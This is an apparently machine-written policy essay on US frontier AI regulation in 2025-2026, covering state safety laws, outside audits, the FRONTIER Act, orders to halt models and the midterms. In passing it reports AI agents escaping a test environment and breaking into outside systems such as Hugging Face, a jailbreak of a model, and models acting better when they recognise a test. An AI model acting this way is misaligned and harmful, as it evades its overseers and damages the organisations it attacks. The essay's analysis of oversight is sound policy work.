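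Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn, through the annual defence bill, and failed. In December 2025 President Trump instead issued an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws. It also told the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered too burdensome and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can make a state law expensive to defend, and might discourage a poorer state from passing one, but it can't repeal one. Hochul signed the RAISE Act days after the order, according to National Law Review.

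The bills of 2026 combined federal duties with limits on states' own powers. The three-year override in the early draft package behind the FRONTIER Act would have set a ceiling, preventing states from demanding more than Congress did. In November, according to Lau and colleagues, Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only state laws that are less strict. The federal rule would then be a floor, and California could continue to demand more. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes.

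Developers have a fair argument for a federal ceiling on state requirements. Fifty different reporting forms would absorb safety staff's time without making any model safer, and Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that it would prefer a federal standard. But New York has copied California, which reduces this problem, and *Trust but Verify* says that Illinois has adopted a similar framework. The case for a ceiling is also weaker while Congress has imposed no duties of its own. Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, but Trump can veto the bills they pass.

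### What legislators proved willing to pass

When Katja Grace wrote about slowing AI in 2022, Steven Byrnes expected any attempt to regulate it to fail. He was wrong about whether legislators would act. Within three years California, home to most American frontier developers, had passed a law on catastrophic risk over OpenAI's opposition, and within four OpenAI was asking for a stricter one. The industry's allies in Congress tried to remove the states' power to legislate on AI, but failed.

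The evidence better supports a narrower pessimism, that American legislators will pass rules on AI only if the rules put little burden on developers. California cut its penalty by 90% and limited reports of lost control to cases of death or injury. Hochul insisted on California's milder text before New York's law took effect. The EU is the main counterexample, since it adopted powers to recall models and to impose fines that would hurt a large company. But few of the developers it regulates are European, so it had less to lose, and it has not yet used either power.

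A mild law can make a stricter one easier to pass. After the Hugging Face attack, Californians could point to the exact definition that had let it go unreported, and OpenAI could propose an amendment instead of arguing about whether to regulate. Yet Newsom's warning about SB 1047, that an incomplete law might give the public a false sense of security, also applies to the law he signed. During the first eight months of 2026, that law required AI incidents to be reported but did not cover the best-known one.

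## 2026: compulsory audits by outsiders

California had to subpoena OpenAI to learn how the company's agents had escaped its control, and says OpenAI answered mainly with public information. An auditor with a legal right of access could have read the company's incident records. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits of frontier developers, and members of Congress introduced a stricter federal bill the same month.

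### What an auditor would do

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) led the most detailed plan for such audits. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outside experts to check a developer's claims about safety and security, and to judge its systems and practices against set standards. Suppose a developer says its filters stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. An audit of that claim might go like this:

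1. The auditor sets the scope: which claim, which versions of the model and which dates. The scope includes versions that only the company's staff use.
2. The company gives the auditor access to the model with and without its filters, to records of training, computing and safety decisions, and to staff for interviews. The auditor may have to read the most sensitive documents on the company's premises.
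3. The auditor repeats some of the company's tests, attacks the filters with methods of its own, and checks in the logs that the filters were running for every customer.
4. The company sees the draft findings and can correct factual errors, but can't change the conclusions.
5. The auditor writes a full report for the board and sometimes a regulator, and a shorter public one without details that would help an attacker. Both give the auditor's level of confidence.
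6. The company repairs the faults and the auditor checks the repairs. If the company refuses, somebody else has to compel it, because an auditor can't.

Testing can miss rare failures. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, an auditor who runs 1,000 tasks has a 10 percent chance of seeing it, and would need to run about 30,000 for a 95 percent chance. A capable model might also behave better when it recognises a test. Records of the model's behaviour in ordinary use are valuable because they cover many more tasks.

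Testing a model is only part of auditing a company. A model on sale might refuse every dangerous request while the developer's staff use a stronger one without filters, or while executives can overrule the safety team. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment, so an audit of how OpenAI isolated its test agents might have prevented the attack, while testing the company's products would not have.

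There is some evidence that outside scrutiny helps. According to Brundage and colleagues, British and American government testers found problems in models before release, and the developers then fixed them. But those developers had volunteered for the tests, and a company with something to hide may cooperate less. Some of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test models or might sell audits.

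### How much confidence an audit can give

Two audits can reach the same conclusion on very different evidence. AVERI therefore proposes four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | What the audit involves | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on what the company provides, and mostly concerns one system | The best existing practice, and AVERI's proposed minimum for frontier AI |
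| AAL-2 | Uses more private information, takes less on the company's word and looks at risks across the company | AVERI's near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still fewer claims on trust and checks more of them directly | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Gathers enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

An auditor working at the first two levels could find carelessness and honest mistakes, but could not rule out that a company was deliberately hiding a dangerous model. Neither the Illinois law nor the federal bill specifies the level of assurance an audit must reach.

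Audit findings can go out of date within days if a developer changes its model. Brundage and colleagues propose that each report list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and that the conclusions expire when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes decisions, with automatic monitoring of the model and a new review after each major release or serious incident.

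### Private regulators with public licences

Governments rarely have enough specialists to audit AI developers themselves. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposed that governments license private companies to do it. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic, and Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar.

They used commercial drones as an example. A government might set a maximum accident rate, license several private regulators and require every drone company to hire one. The private regulators would decide which tests and safeguards their clients needed, and would compete for business by finding cheaper or better methods. The government would check the results and could take away the licence of a regulator that performed poorly.

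This differs from self-regulation because the government, not the industry, decides what result the companies must achieve. But *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, says officials still need enough expertise to judge the results and to make losing a licence a realistic threat.

Clark and Hadfield discuss two cases in which a mixture of public and private oversight failed. Credit rating agencies gave high ratings to risky securities before the 2008 financial crisis, and American aviation officials let Boeing do much of the safety checking of its own 737 MAX before two of the planes crashed. Clark and Hadfield find more hopeful examples in private certification of medical devices and in the approved bodies that regulate British lawyers.

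Private regulators are harder to evaluate for frontier AI than for drones. With drones, officials can compare the number of accidents among each regulator's clients. No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and even one might do unacceptable harm, so officials would have to judge the regulators by their methods. That requires much of the expertise the government wanted the regulators to supply.

California adopted a voluntary version, SB 813, which Governor Newsom approved on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the law, says it sets up "independent verification organizations" to assess AI systems, with requirements for the organizations' expertise and methods. The version the state senate passed in January, by 31 votes to 7, named a new AI Standards and Safety Commission in its title, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 813*,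 but the final law puts the existing Government Operations Agency in charge.

Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws make it easier to find a credible auditor, but they don't require frontier developers to hire one, and the developers most likely to volunteer for an audit are those that expect to pass.

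### What Illinois requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which requires outside audits, on 6 July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as largely similar to the California and New York laws, apart from the audits. New York's legislature had also passed an audit requirement, but negotiators removed it from the RAISE Act after months of industry lobbying, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Technology companies lobbied hard against the Illinois bill, but Anthropic and OpenAI did not join them.

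Illinois's AI safety law requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year to hire an outsider annually to check whether they have complied with the law and whether their internal controls work. The duty begins on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies if that is later, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains.

A version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* from before final passage sets out how these audits would work. The auditor must employ or hire people with technical expertise in frontier safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but may forbid note-taking or make the auditor work on its premises. The developer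 then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

An auditor who finds a breach explains it and recommends improvements. The attorney general can then sue, but the public can't, according to Wilson Sonsini. The audit makes suing easier because officials don't have to discover the breach themselves.

As with SB 53, a company that promises very little can comply easily. An audit doesn't change that, though a detailed report on the company's controls might embarrass it into promising more.

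### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three sponsors from each party. Their June discussion draft would have required every developer with revenue above $500 million to hire a licensed auditor every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The introduced bill has two kinds of audit instead.

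The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a "large" developer to undergo a yearly check much like the one in Illinois. A "very large" developer would also need continuous assessment by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough, regardless of what the company promised.

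| | Illinois, SB 315 | FRONTIER Act, large developers | FRONTIER Act, very large developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of company | Revenue above $500 million in a year | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years |
| Question for the auditor | Did the developer comply? | Did the developer comply? | Are the safeguards adequate? |
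| Frequency | Yearly, from 2028 | Yearly, from a year after enactment | Continuous, with a report at least every six months |
| Auditor | Competent outsider | Competent outsider | Licensed IVO |
| Who receives the report first | Developer | Developer | Developer and Commerce Department together |

All three apply only to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations.

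The IVO sends its report to the government and the developer at the same time, which prevents the company from suppressing or softening it. The developer then has 14 days to say how it will fix any faults, and the IVO has seven days to judge whether the plan is adequate. If the IVO later learns that a favourable conclusion no longer holds, it must report this within seven days. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary can consider ordering the company to stop.

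The bill would fine a very large developer up to $1 million per violation for each day that it denied access, failed to respond or misled officials. A year-long violation could cost $365 million. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, that is 1.8 percent of revenue, which might matter to its directors in a way that California's single $1 million fine would not.

Safeguards count as "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $300 billion of benefits and had a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, so the model would pass. It would pass even if a $1 billion precaution could halve the danger, because the test compares total benefits with total risk, not the cost of an extra precaution with the harm it would prevent. The Commerce Department could correct this in the minimum requirements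 it must write under the bill.

An IVO could lose its licence if a model it approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This gives it a strong reason to report faults, and perhaps to report trivial ones to protect itself. The bill also protects IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes. Without that protection, few companies might accept the work, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But it also means that almost the only thing keeping IVOs honest is the threat of losing their licence.

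The first assessments by a licensed IVO might not arrive until early 2029. If the bill became law in January 2027, the department would have until about July to write its rules. Once it licensed the first available IVO, very large developers would have a year to hire one, and the first report could come six months later. Any delay in writing the rules would push that date back.

As introduced, the bill would also stop states from requiring their own audits of frontier developers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the Illinois law as one the bill targets, so Congress could block the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

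Saxena reported that by September Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a House vote in December. Instead, Trahan spent November rewriting the bill, and Lau and colleagues report that she might proceed without Obernolte. Her version would leave stricter state laws in force and require more incident reports. Developers would also have to disclose their work on recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to build its own successors with little human involvement, and let auditors examine it. Outside access is especially useful for overseeing this work because it happens inside a company, where no customer would see it.

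### When the company pays its auditor

In Illinois and under the federal bill, the developer would choose and pay its auditor. This creates a conflict of interest even with a ban on paying for good results, because the auditor still wants the developer to hire it again the next year.

The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where certain factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. They published the results in 2013, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a different system, which ran for two years. Its auditors were assigned to factories at random and received a fixed fee from a common fund. Other engineers remeasured some of the chimneys to check the auditors' readings, and in the second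 year auditors earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when 59 percent actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories they audited also reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a typical factory from the 50th percentile of pollution to about the 42nd.

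The old system encouraged auditors to lie, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an auditor has n equally valuable clients. If it reports one client's faults honestly, it loses that client, and with it 1/n of its income. If it lies and an inspector catches it, it loses its licence and all its income. Lying is therefore more profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is greater than 1/n. That threshold is 5 percent for an auditor with 20 clients and 50 percent for one with two. Real auditors also have consciences and reputations, and not every client dismisses a critical auditor. But only a handful of companies are likely to qualify as very large developers, so most of their auditors would have few clients.

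If a public body assigned the auditors, they would not lose a client by reporting honestly, and even a small chance of a second check would discourage them from lying. This part of the Gujarat result probably applies to AI too. Developers could pay into a common fund, much as the FRONTIER Act already makes them pay fees for a federal register. The Commerce Department could then draw each company's auditor from those with the right skills and no conflict of interest.

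The second measurements are harder to copy in AI audits. Gujarat had a numerical limit for each pollutant, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney's emissions. There is no agreed way to measure the risk that a model will escape control. Inspectors could still repeat parts of an AI audit, such as checking whether a company ran a promised test or how often its filters failed. The FRONTIER Act would let officials order a fresh assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, but it doesn't require them to recheck audits at random.

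Gujarat's regulator could also close a factory or cut off its electricity, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which were most at risk of such penalties. Honest reports alone might therefore have achieved much less. Because the researchers changed several things at once, their results don't show whether random assignment, central payment or the second measurements mattered most.

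AVERI would make auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between audit firms and AI developers. It calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. It also proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees accounting firms.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside frontier developers. Anthropic committed to admitting them, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would do the same. An embedded evaluator could watch decisions as the company makes them, while a yearly auditor has to reconstruct them from records. The evaluator could also see models that the company never releases.

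Large American banks already have government examiners who work among their staff. Those examiners answer to a regulator, and a bank can't dismiss them. An AI company that admits evaluators voluntarily can limit what they see or ask them to leave. The evaluators may also become less critical after working beside the same colleagues for years.

Three days after Amodei's proposal, OpenAI went further and backed parts of the FRONTIER Act. According to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, this was its first support for a federal requirement of this kind. The pledges themselves have had less visible effect. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (late November 2026) reports that developers say they want outside evaluators, but names none working at either company.

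### Objections from the Center for Democracy and Technology

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group in Washington, published a critical paper on outside assessment that September. One concern was that audits could become "regulatory moats" that protect large companies from smaller competitors. The bill's thresholds largely address this, since a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor. The concern applies more to requirements outside the bill. AVERI wants governments to favour audited systems when they buy AI. A small developer might then need an expensive audit to win a contract, even if no law required one.

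CDT also notes that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophes and could miss harm to civil rights and liberties. That is true of the Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act. AVERI's broader plan covers addiction and self-harm, but an audit of everything would take longer and need many more kinds of experts. Legislators could reasonably start with the most serious dangers if they leave other laws in place for the rest.

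Its best-supported warning, given what happened in Gujarat, is about capture, in which auditors come to serve the companies they check. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, likewise argues that the FRONTIER Act lacks truly independent verification, as well as records made at the time of each decision. Without such records, he argues, oversight starts too late. The bill makes companies keep audit reports and supporting material for five years, but auditors can't examine discussions that nobody recorded.

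Miranda Bogen of CDT, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, says outside testers can't change a company's behaviour without other tools. Brundage and colleagues agree that auditing can't replace regulation, and that companies need strong incentives to meet the standards auditors apply. Publicity may provide some incentive, because customers and insurers can avoid a company that gets a bad report.

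The FRONTIER Act would let officials stop a model only if the danger were imminent. For a serious but less urgent fault, the developer would have to describe its plan, and the IVO could call the plan inadequate. The bill sets no specific fine for failing to repair the fault and lets the Commerce Department decide when repairs become compulsory. Congress could instead set a deadline for repairs and a daily fine for missing it.

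## 2026: incidents, orders to stop and an election

Before 2026, a federal power to stop dangerous models, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, seemed so unlikely that some people in AI safety saw little point in campaigning for it. They expected a "warning shot", a frightening accident that would persuade officials faster than years of briefings, and thought advocates could do research while they waited.

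The usual reply is that an accident changes policy only if people already know what it means. An official who has never heard of loss of control may treat a break-in by an AI agent as an ordinary hack and order better passwords. Segerie argues in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* that Anthropic's Fable 5 model briefly drew attention in 2026, but that policymakers still worried about the wrong risks. At the last G7, governments prioritized child safety among the dangers of AI. The ministers' declaration mentioned cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction but not loss of control.

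If an accident holds officials' attention for a few months, a campaign that starts on the day of the accident will probably be too late. Campaigners in other fields expect a major reform to take six to ten years. The foundation Arnold Ventures campaigned for eight years and spent about $100 million before Congress let Medicare negotiate some drug prices in 2022.

A simple formula shows what each side has to believe. Let w be the chance that a warning shot comes in time, a the chance that a good law follows if advocates have prepared, and b the chance if they have not. Let c be what early advocacy adds if no warning comes. The gain from starting early is then

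w(a − b) + (1 − w)c

With invented values of 60 percent for w, 30 for a, 10 for b and 2 for c, early advocacy raises the chance of a good law by 12.8 percentage points. Waiting leaves that chance unchanged only if preparation makes no difference, with or without an accident. If preparation matters more after an accident than without one, people who are confident that an accident will happen have more reason to start early.

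### The incidents and the calls to slow down

In 2026, AI agents built by several leading developers entered other organisations' computer systems without permission. Nobody died, and the public could see what had happened, so the incidents fit the definition of a warning shot well.

Some of the loudest reactions came from inside the industry. Employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. That month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the industry to slow down. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, he feared that agents acting together might take over the whole internet within a year, perhaps in six months.

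On 25 September OpenAI announced that it had paused training of its most capable models and would resume only when it was confident that it had better safeguards. Pausing is a much greater sacrifice for a developer than signing a statement. But OpenAI alone would judge when the safeguards were good enough, and no rule required its competitors to pause.

President Trump dismissed the calls to slow down as "negative forces", CNA reports. According to AP, he saw the industry as vital to competition with other countries and to the stock market. The voluntary White House accord followed at the end of September.

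### The order that took two models offline

An order from Trump's own administration had already led a developer to take models offline. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Fable 5, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter barring foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer to ensure it complied, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

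Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the government acted after learning that Fable 5 had a "jailbreak", a way of getting round the safeguards that stop a model from answering dangerous requests. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and warned that the same approach could halt every new release by every frontier developer.

That warning had some basis. The British government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found weaknesses in every system it tested (Congressional Research Service, *Federal Government and Anthropic*, 2026). If a jailbreak alone justifies an order, officials could stop almost any model. The better argument for the order is that Fable 5 belonged to a class of models unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so a jailbreak could do more damage. But no published rule specified how capable a model had to be before a jailbreak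 would count against it.

The legal basis was also new. Export law normally covers transfers of sensitive technology, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) describes how the commerce secretary stretched it to cover the mere use of a model. Export law was a poor fit for the danger, because an American could exploit the same jailbreak. Just Security adds that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Some observers suspected a link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, after which the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February.

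Anthropic tried to get the order lifted by negotiating, and its executives planned to meet Commerce Department officials on 15 June. The department lifted the order on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Some analysts complained that the process behind the reversal was opaque. The sudden loss of the models renewed efforts in other countries to depend less on American technology, according to the Congressional Research Service.

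The Pentagon dispute suggests how long a court challenge to the export order might have taken. Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. A judge in California temporarily blocked one of the Pentagon's designations 17 days later, and in August ruled that the Pentagon had violated the company's constitutional rights. An appeals court in Washington upheld a second designation, made under a different statute, on 25 September. The export order lasted 18 days, so even a preliminary ruling as quick as the one in California would have come only a day before the order ended.

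### Anthropic's draft bill

Amodei wanted the government to have this kind of power. In June he wrote that regulators should block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. In October *Politico* revealed that Anthropic had been showing some members of Congress a draft bill.

The rules would apply only to the largest developers. The framework on which Anthropic based the bill covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations, made by companies that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research, according to Quartz (2026). According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), developers would have to test for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents. Outside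 evaluators would review each company regularly. The companies could pay them, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result.

Stopping a model would take several steps:

1. An evaluator who finds an imminent risk of a listed kind tells the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
2. The department decides whether there is a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.
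3. The department asks a federal judge in Washington to halt the model.
4. The judge may suspend its release or its use, including use inside the company. No other federal agency may suspend it.

Critics mainly objected that the threshold for government action was too high. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) points out that the government couldn't act against a model likely to kill only a few people, or against one that enabled fraud. Anthropic replied that it had taken the figures from California law, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same ones. But California's SB 53 uses them to determine which risks a developer must assess and disclose, while Anthropic's draft uses them to determine when the government may intervene, where setting them too high is much more serious.

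The word "imminent" may matter more than the dollar figure. A halt is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent, multiplied by the chance of that harm, exceeds the cost of the halt. Anthropic's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year in May, so even if the June order had stopped all its sales for 18 days, the company would have lost about $2.3 billion. At that cost, a halt is worth ordering to avert a $100 billion disaster if its chance is above 2.3 percent, or a $10 trillion disaster if its chance is about 1 in 4,000. Revenue is a rough measure of the cost, since customers may lose more than they pay or may switch to an older model. Even so, a judge who reads "imminent" as "likely to happen soon" would refuse many halts that this comparison supports.

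Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode found further obstacles in the bill. The department would have to explain in detail why nothing less than a halt would prevent the catastrophe, and the judge would give the department's view no special weight. The judge would also have to consider the harm to the developer, but would not be told to consider the harm of leaving the model running. thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces Calvin's analysis, along with a complaint from Nate Soares of MIRI that the bill would make it harder for a court to stop a dangerous AI project.

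Anthropic wants a high bar for halting models because officials can abuse the power to do so. A federal judge's earlier finding that the Pentagon violated Anthropic's rights supports this concern. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable", agreed that emergency powers are the easiest for a president to turn against a company he dislikes. He still thought the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, because it would give officials almost no power to write detailed rules and would not license the evaluators. He expected unlicensed evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least troublesome reviews. But he preferred Anthropic's provisions on continuous auditing and access to information.

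The remaining disagreement is over who should bear the burden of waiting for a court to decide. thezvi would let the government take a model down first and argue the case afterwards. Congress could limit the damage from bad-faith orders by making every order lapse after, say, ten days unless a judge renewed it. The government could still act in a real emergency without first winning a trial.

The draft would also override state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic had said in June that Congress should not override state law without passing a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. The draft is weaker than that framework in at least one respect, because its grounds for stopping a model omit AI that speeds up the development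 of AI, one of the four kinds of catastrophic risk the framework named. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act, said the draft was also weaker than existing state law in places.

Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, conceded that the threshold for ordering a halt must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power, and promised to revise the section on state laws. He also pointed out that the draft requires a report whenever a model breaks out of its test environment and gains access to outside systems, which would close the gap that the Hugging Face attack had exposed in SB 53. thezvi quotes his reply in full in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. thezvi welcomed the power to halt a company's internal use of a model, but thought Anthropic had offered a compromise just as its opponents were losing ground.

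### Off switches and state judges

An order to stop a model only works if the developer can carry it out. On 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed the AI Kill Switch Act. The bill would require the largest companies to build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their models, and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

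The requirement adds little for models that customers reach over the internet, because a developer can already close the service, as Anthropic did in June. It would be more useful for agents working inside a company, which may be running on thousands of machines with access to important systems. A switch does not help once someone has stolen or downloaded the weights. A sudden shutdown can also hurt a hospital or bank that depends on the model, so the power to slow a model down could be worth having too.

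Crowell & Moring's summary says Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents. If that means after the harm has begun, this is a more serious limit, because a shutdown would do little against an accident too large to survive.

On 28 September Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state judge to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that Uthmeier wrote in the motion that OpenAI's leaders kept asking governments to restrain them, and that Florida was answering their cry for help. OpenAI pointed to the pause it had announced three days earlier and said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, according to FOX 13's *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI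 model development*. News reports up to early December mention no ruling.

| Power | Who decides | Grounds | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| June export order | Commerce Department | National security | Foreigners' access to named models |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Commerce secretary | Imminent catastrophic risk | Development, release or internal use |
| Anthropic's draft | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent risk above $1 billion or 50 people, from three sources | Release or use, including internal use |
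| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Homeland Security secretary | Certain catastrophic incidents | Operation of a system |
| Florida's motion | State judge, at the attorney general's request | Harm to Floridians and deception | Development without outside approval |

A state judge is independent of the White House, which matters when the president opposes restrictions. But the judge would have to decide which safeguards are good enough for a frontier model, with no agency to advise the court and no criteria set by statute. Calvin read Anthropic's draft as a measure that would stop states from enforcing such orders at all.

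### A ban, and a campaign for a halt

Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would go much further, barring the release of superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until the government had set up an agency to protect the public. In early December Sanders told the Senate that AI development should count as a national emergency.

Supporters of a ban can argue that it removes the need to prove imminent danger. If nobody knows how to control an AI system far more capable than people, a regulator can't sensibly approve one, whatever documents the developer submits. A ban would also apply to every American company, so none would lose ground to a domestic rival by obeying it.

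The bill's definition of superintelligence is a weakness. According to Crowell & Moring, its criteria include speeding up AI research and getting into secured systems without permission. Ordinary coding tools already speed up AI research to some degree, and agents broke into secured systems in 2026. Unless the bill requires a high level of these abilities or a combination of them, it could ban systems already on sale. It also wouldn't bind developers in China, so its effect on the total danger depends partly on whether China would respond with its own limits or press ahead.

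Other Democrats want narrower limits, on recursive self-improvement. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to prohibit models capable of it until federal safeguards are in place, with criminal penalties for employees who disable technical safeguards. Abdul El-Sayed, elected to the Senate from Michigan in November, wants to ban both recursive self-improvement and superintelligence. Self-improvement could make AI advance too quickly for regulators to follow. But it happens gradually and inside companies, so inspectors would have to decide how much of the research AI may do before the ban applies.

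A new group called Irreplaceable wants all frontier AI development to stop. In December it launched a campaign costing at least $1 million and modelled on the 1980s movement to freeze the building of nuclear weapons. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a halt would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. The House passed a non-binding resolution for a nuclear freeze in 1983, but the United States never adopted one. Rohin Shah objected in 2022 that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a halt and cause a sudden jump when it ended. That objection would be weaker if "all frontier AI development" included research as well as training runs.

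### The November election

Democrats won control of both houses of Congress on 3 November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They also took six governorships from Republicans, which gave them 30, their first majority since 2011.

Local ballots in ten states included 41 measures on restricting data centres, and the industry lost all but one, according to The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections*, though some results were not final when the tally appeared. The measures ranged from outright bans to advisory votes, and more than half were in Ohio.

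In NBC's exit poll, 23 percent of voters said that data centres, or possibly AI and data centres together, were crucial to their vote for Congress, and another 33 percent called the issue a major factor. The Free Press Journal gives the issue as "AI and data centers", while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. Under either wording, a voter angry about noise from a nearby data centre could have called the issue important without having any view on AI models. Voters ranked the economy, petrol prices, corruption and the state of democracy as greater concerns.

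Spending was less one-sided than the votes. Meta put $65 million into the elections and then took back $25 million, according to a report that thezvi quotes. The remaining $40 million was twice Anthropic's February gift to the pro-regulation group Public First Action. Nazzaro and Frazin's statement that voters rejected industry-backed candidates is a general verdict rather than a count of each committee's wins and losses. Even a full count would not show how much the money mattered, because voters were turning against Republicans anyway.

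The winners include Scott Wiener, who wrote the frontier AI bills SB 1047 and SB 53 and won a House seat in California. He wants federal safety requirements with independent verification and fines.

### What voters were worried about

Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of concern about loss of control. In August, survey researchers asked 1,000 American adults about having a data centre built in their community, and 65 percent were opposed. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* gives the reasons people offered in their own words:

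| Reason | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Damage to the environment | 28% |
| Noise and other effects on quality of life | 15% |
| Distrust of AI or the AI industry | 13% |
| Higher utility bills | 10% |

Only the third reason concerns AI itself, and it covers people who distrust the industry for reasons unrelated to catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said data centres symbolised both rising energy prices and voters' fear of losing their livelihoods to AI.

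Americans express more worry when asked about AI itself. In a September poll by AP and NORC, a research organisation, 64 percent of Americans thought AI had developed too fast. AP says the public overwhelmingly wants the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most voters expect AI to do more harm than good, and that these were the voters who opposed data centres nearby.

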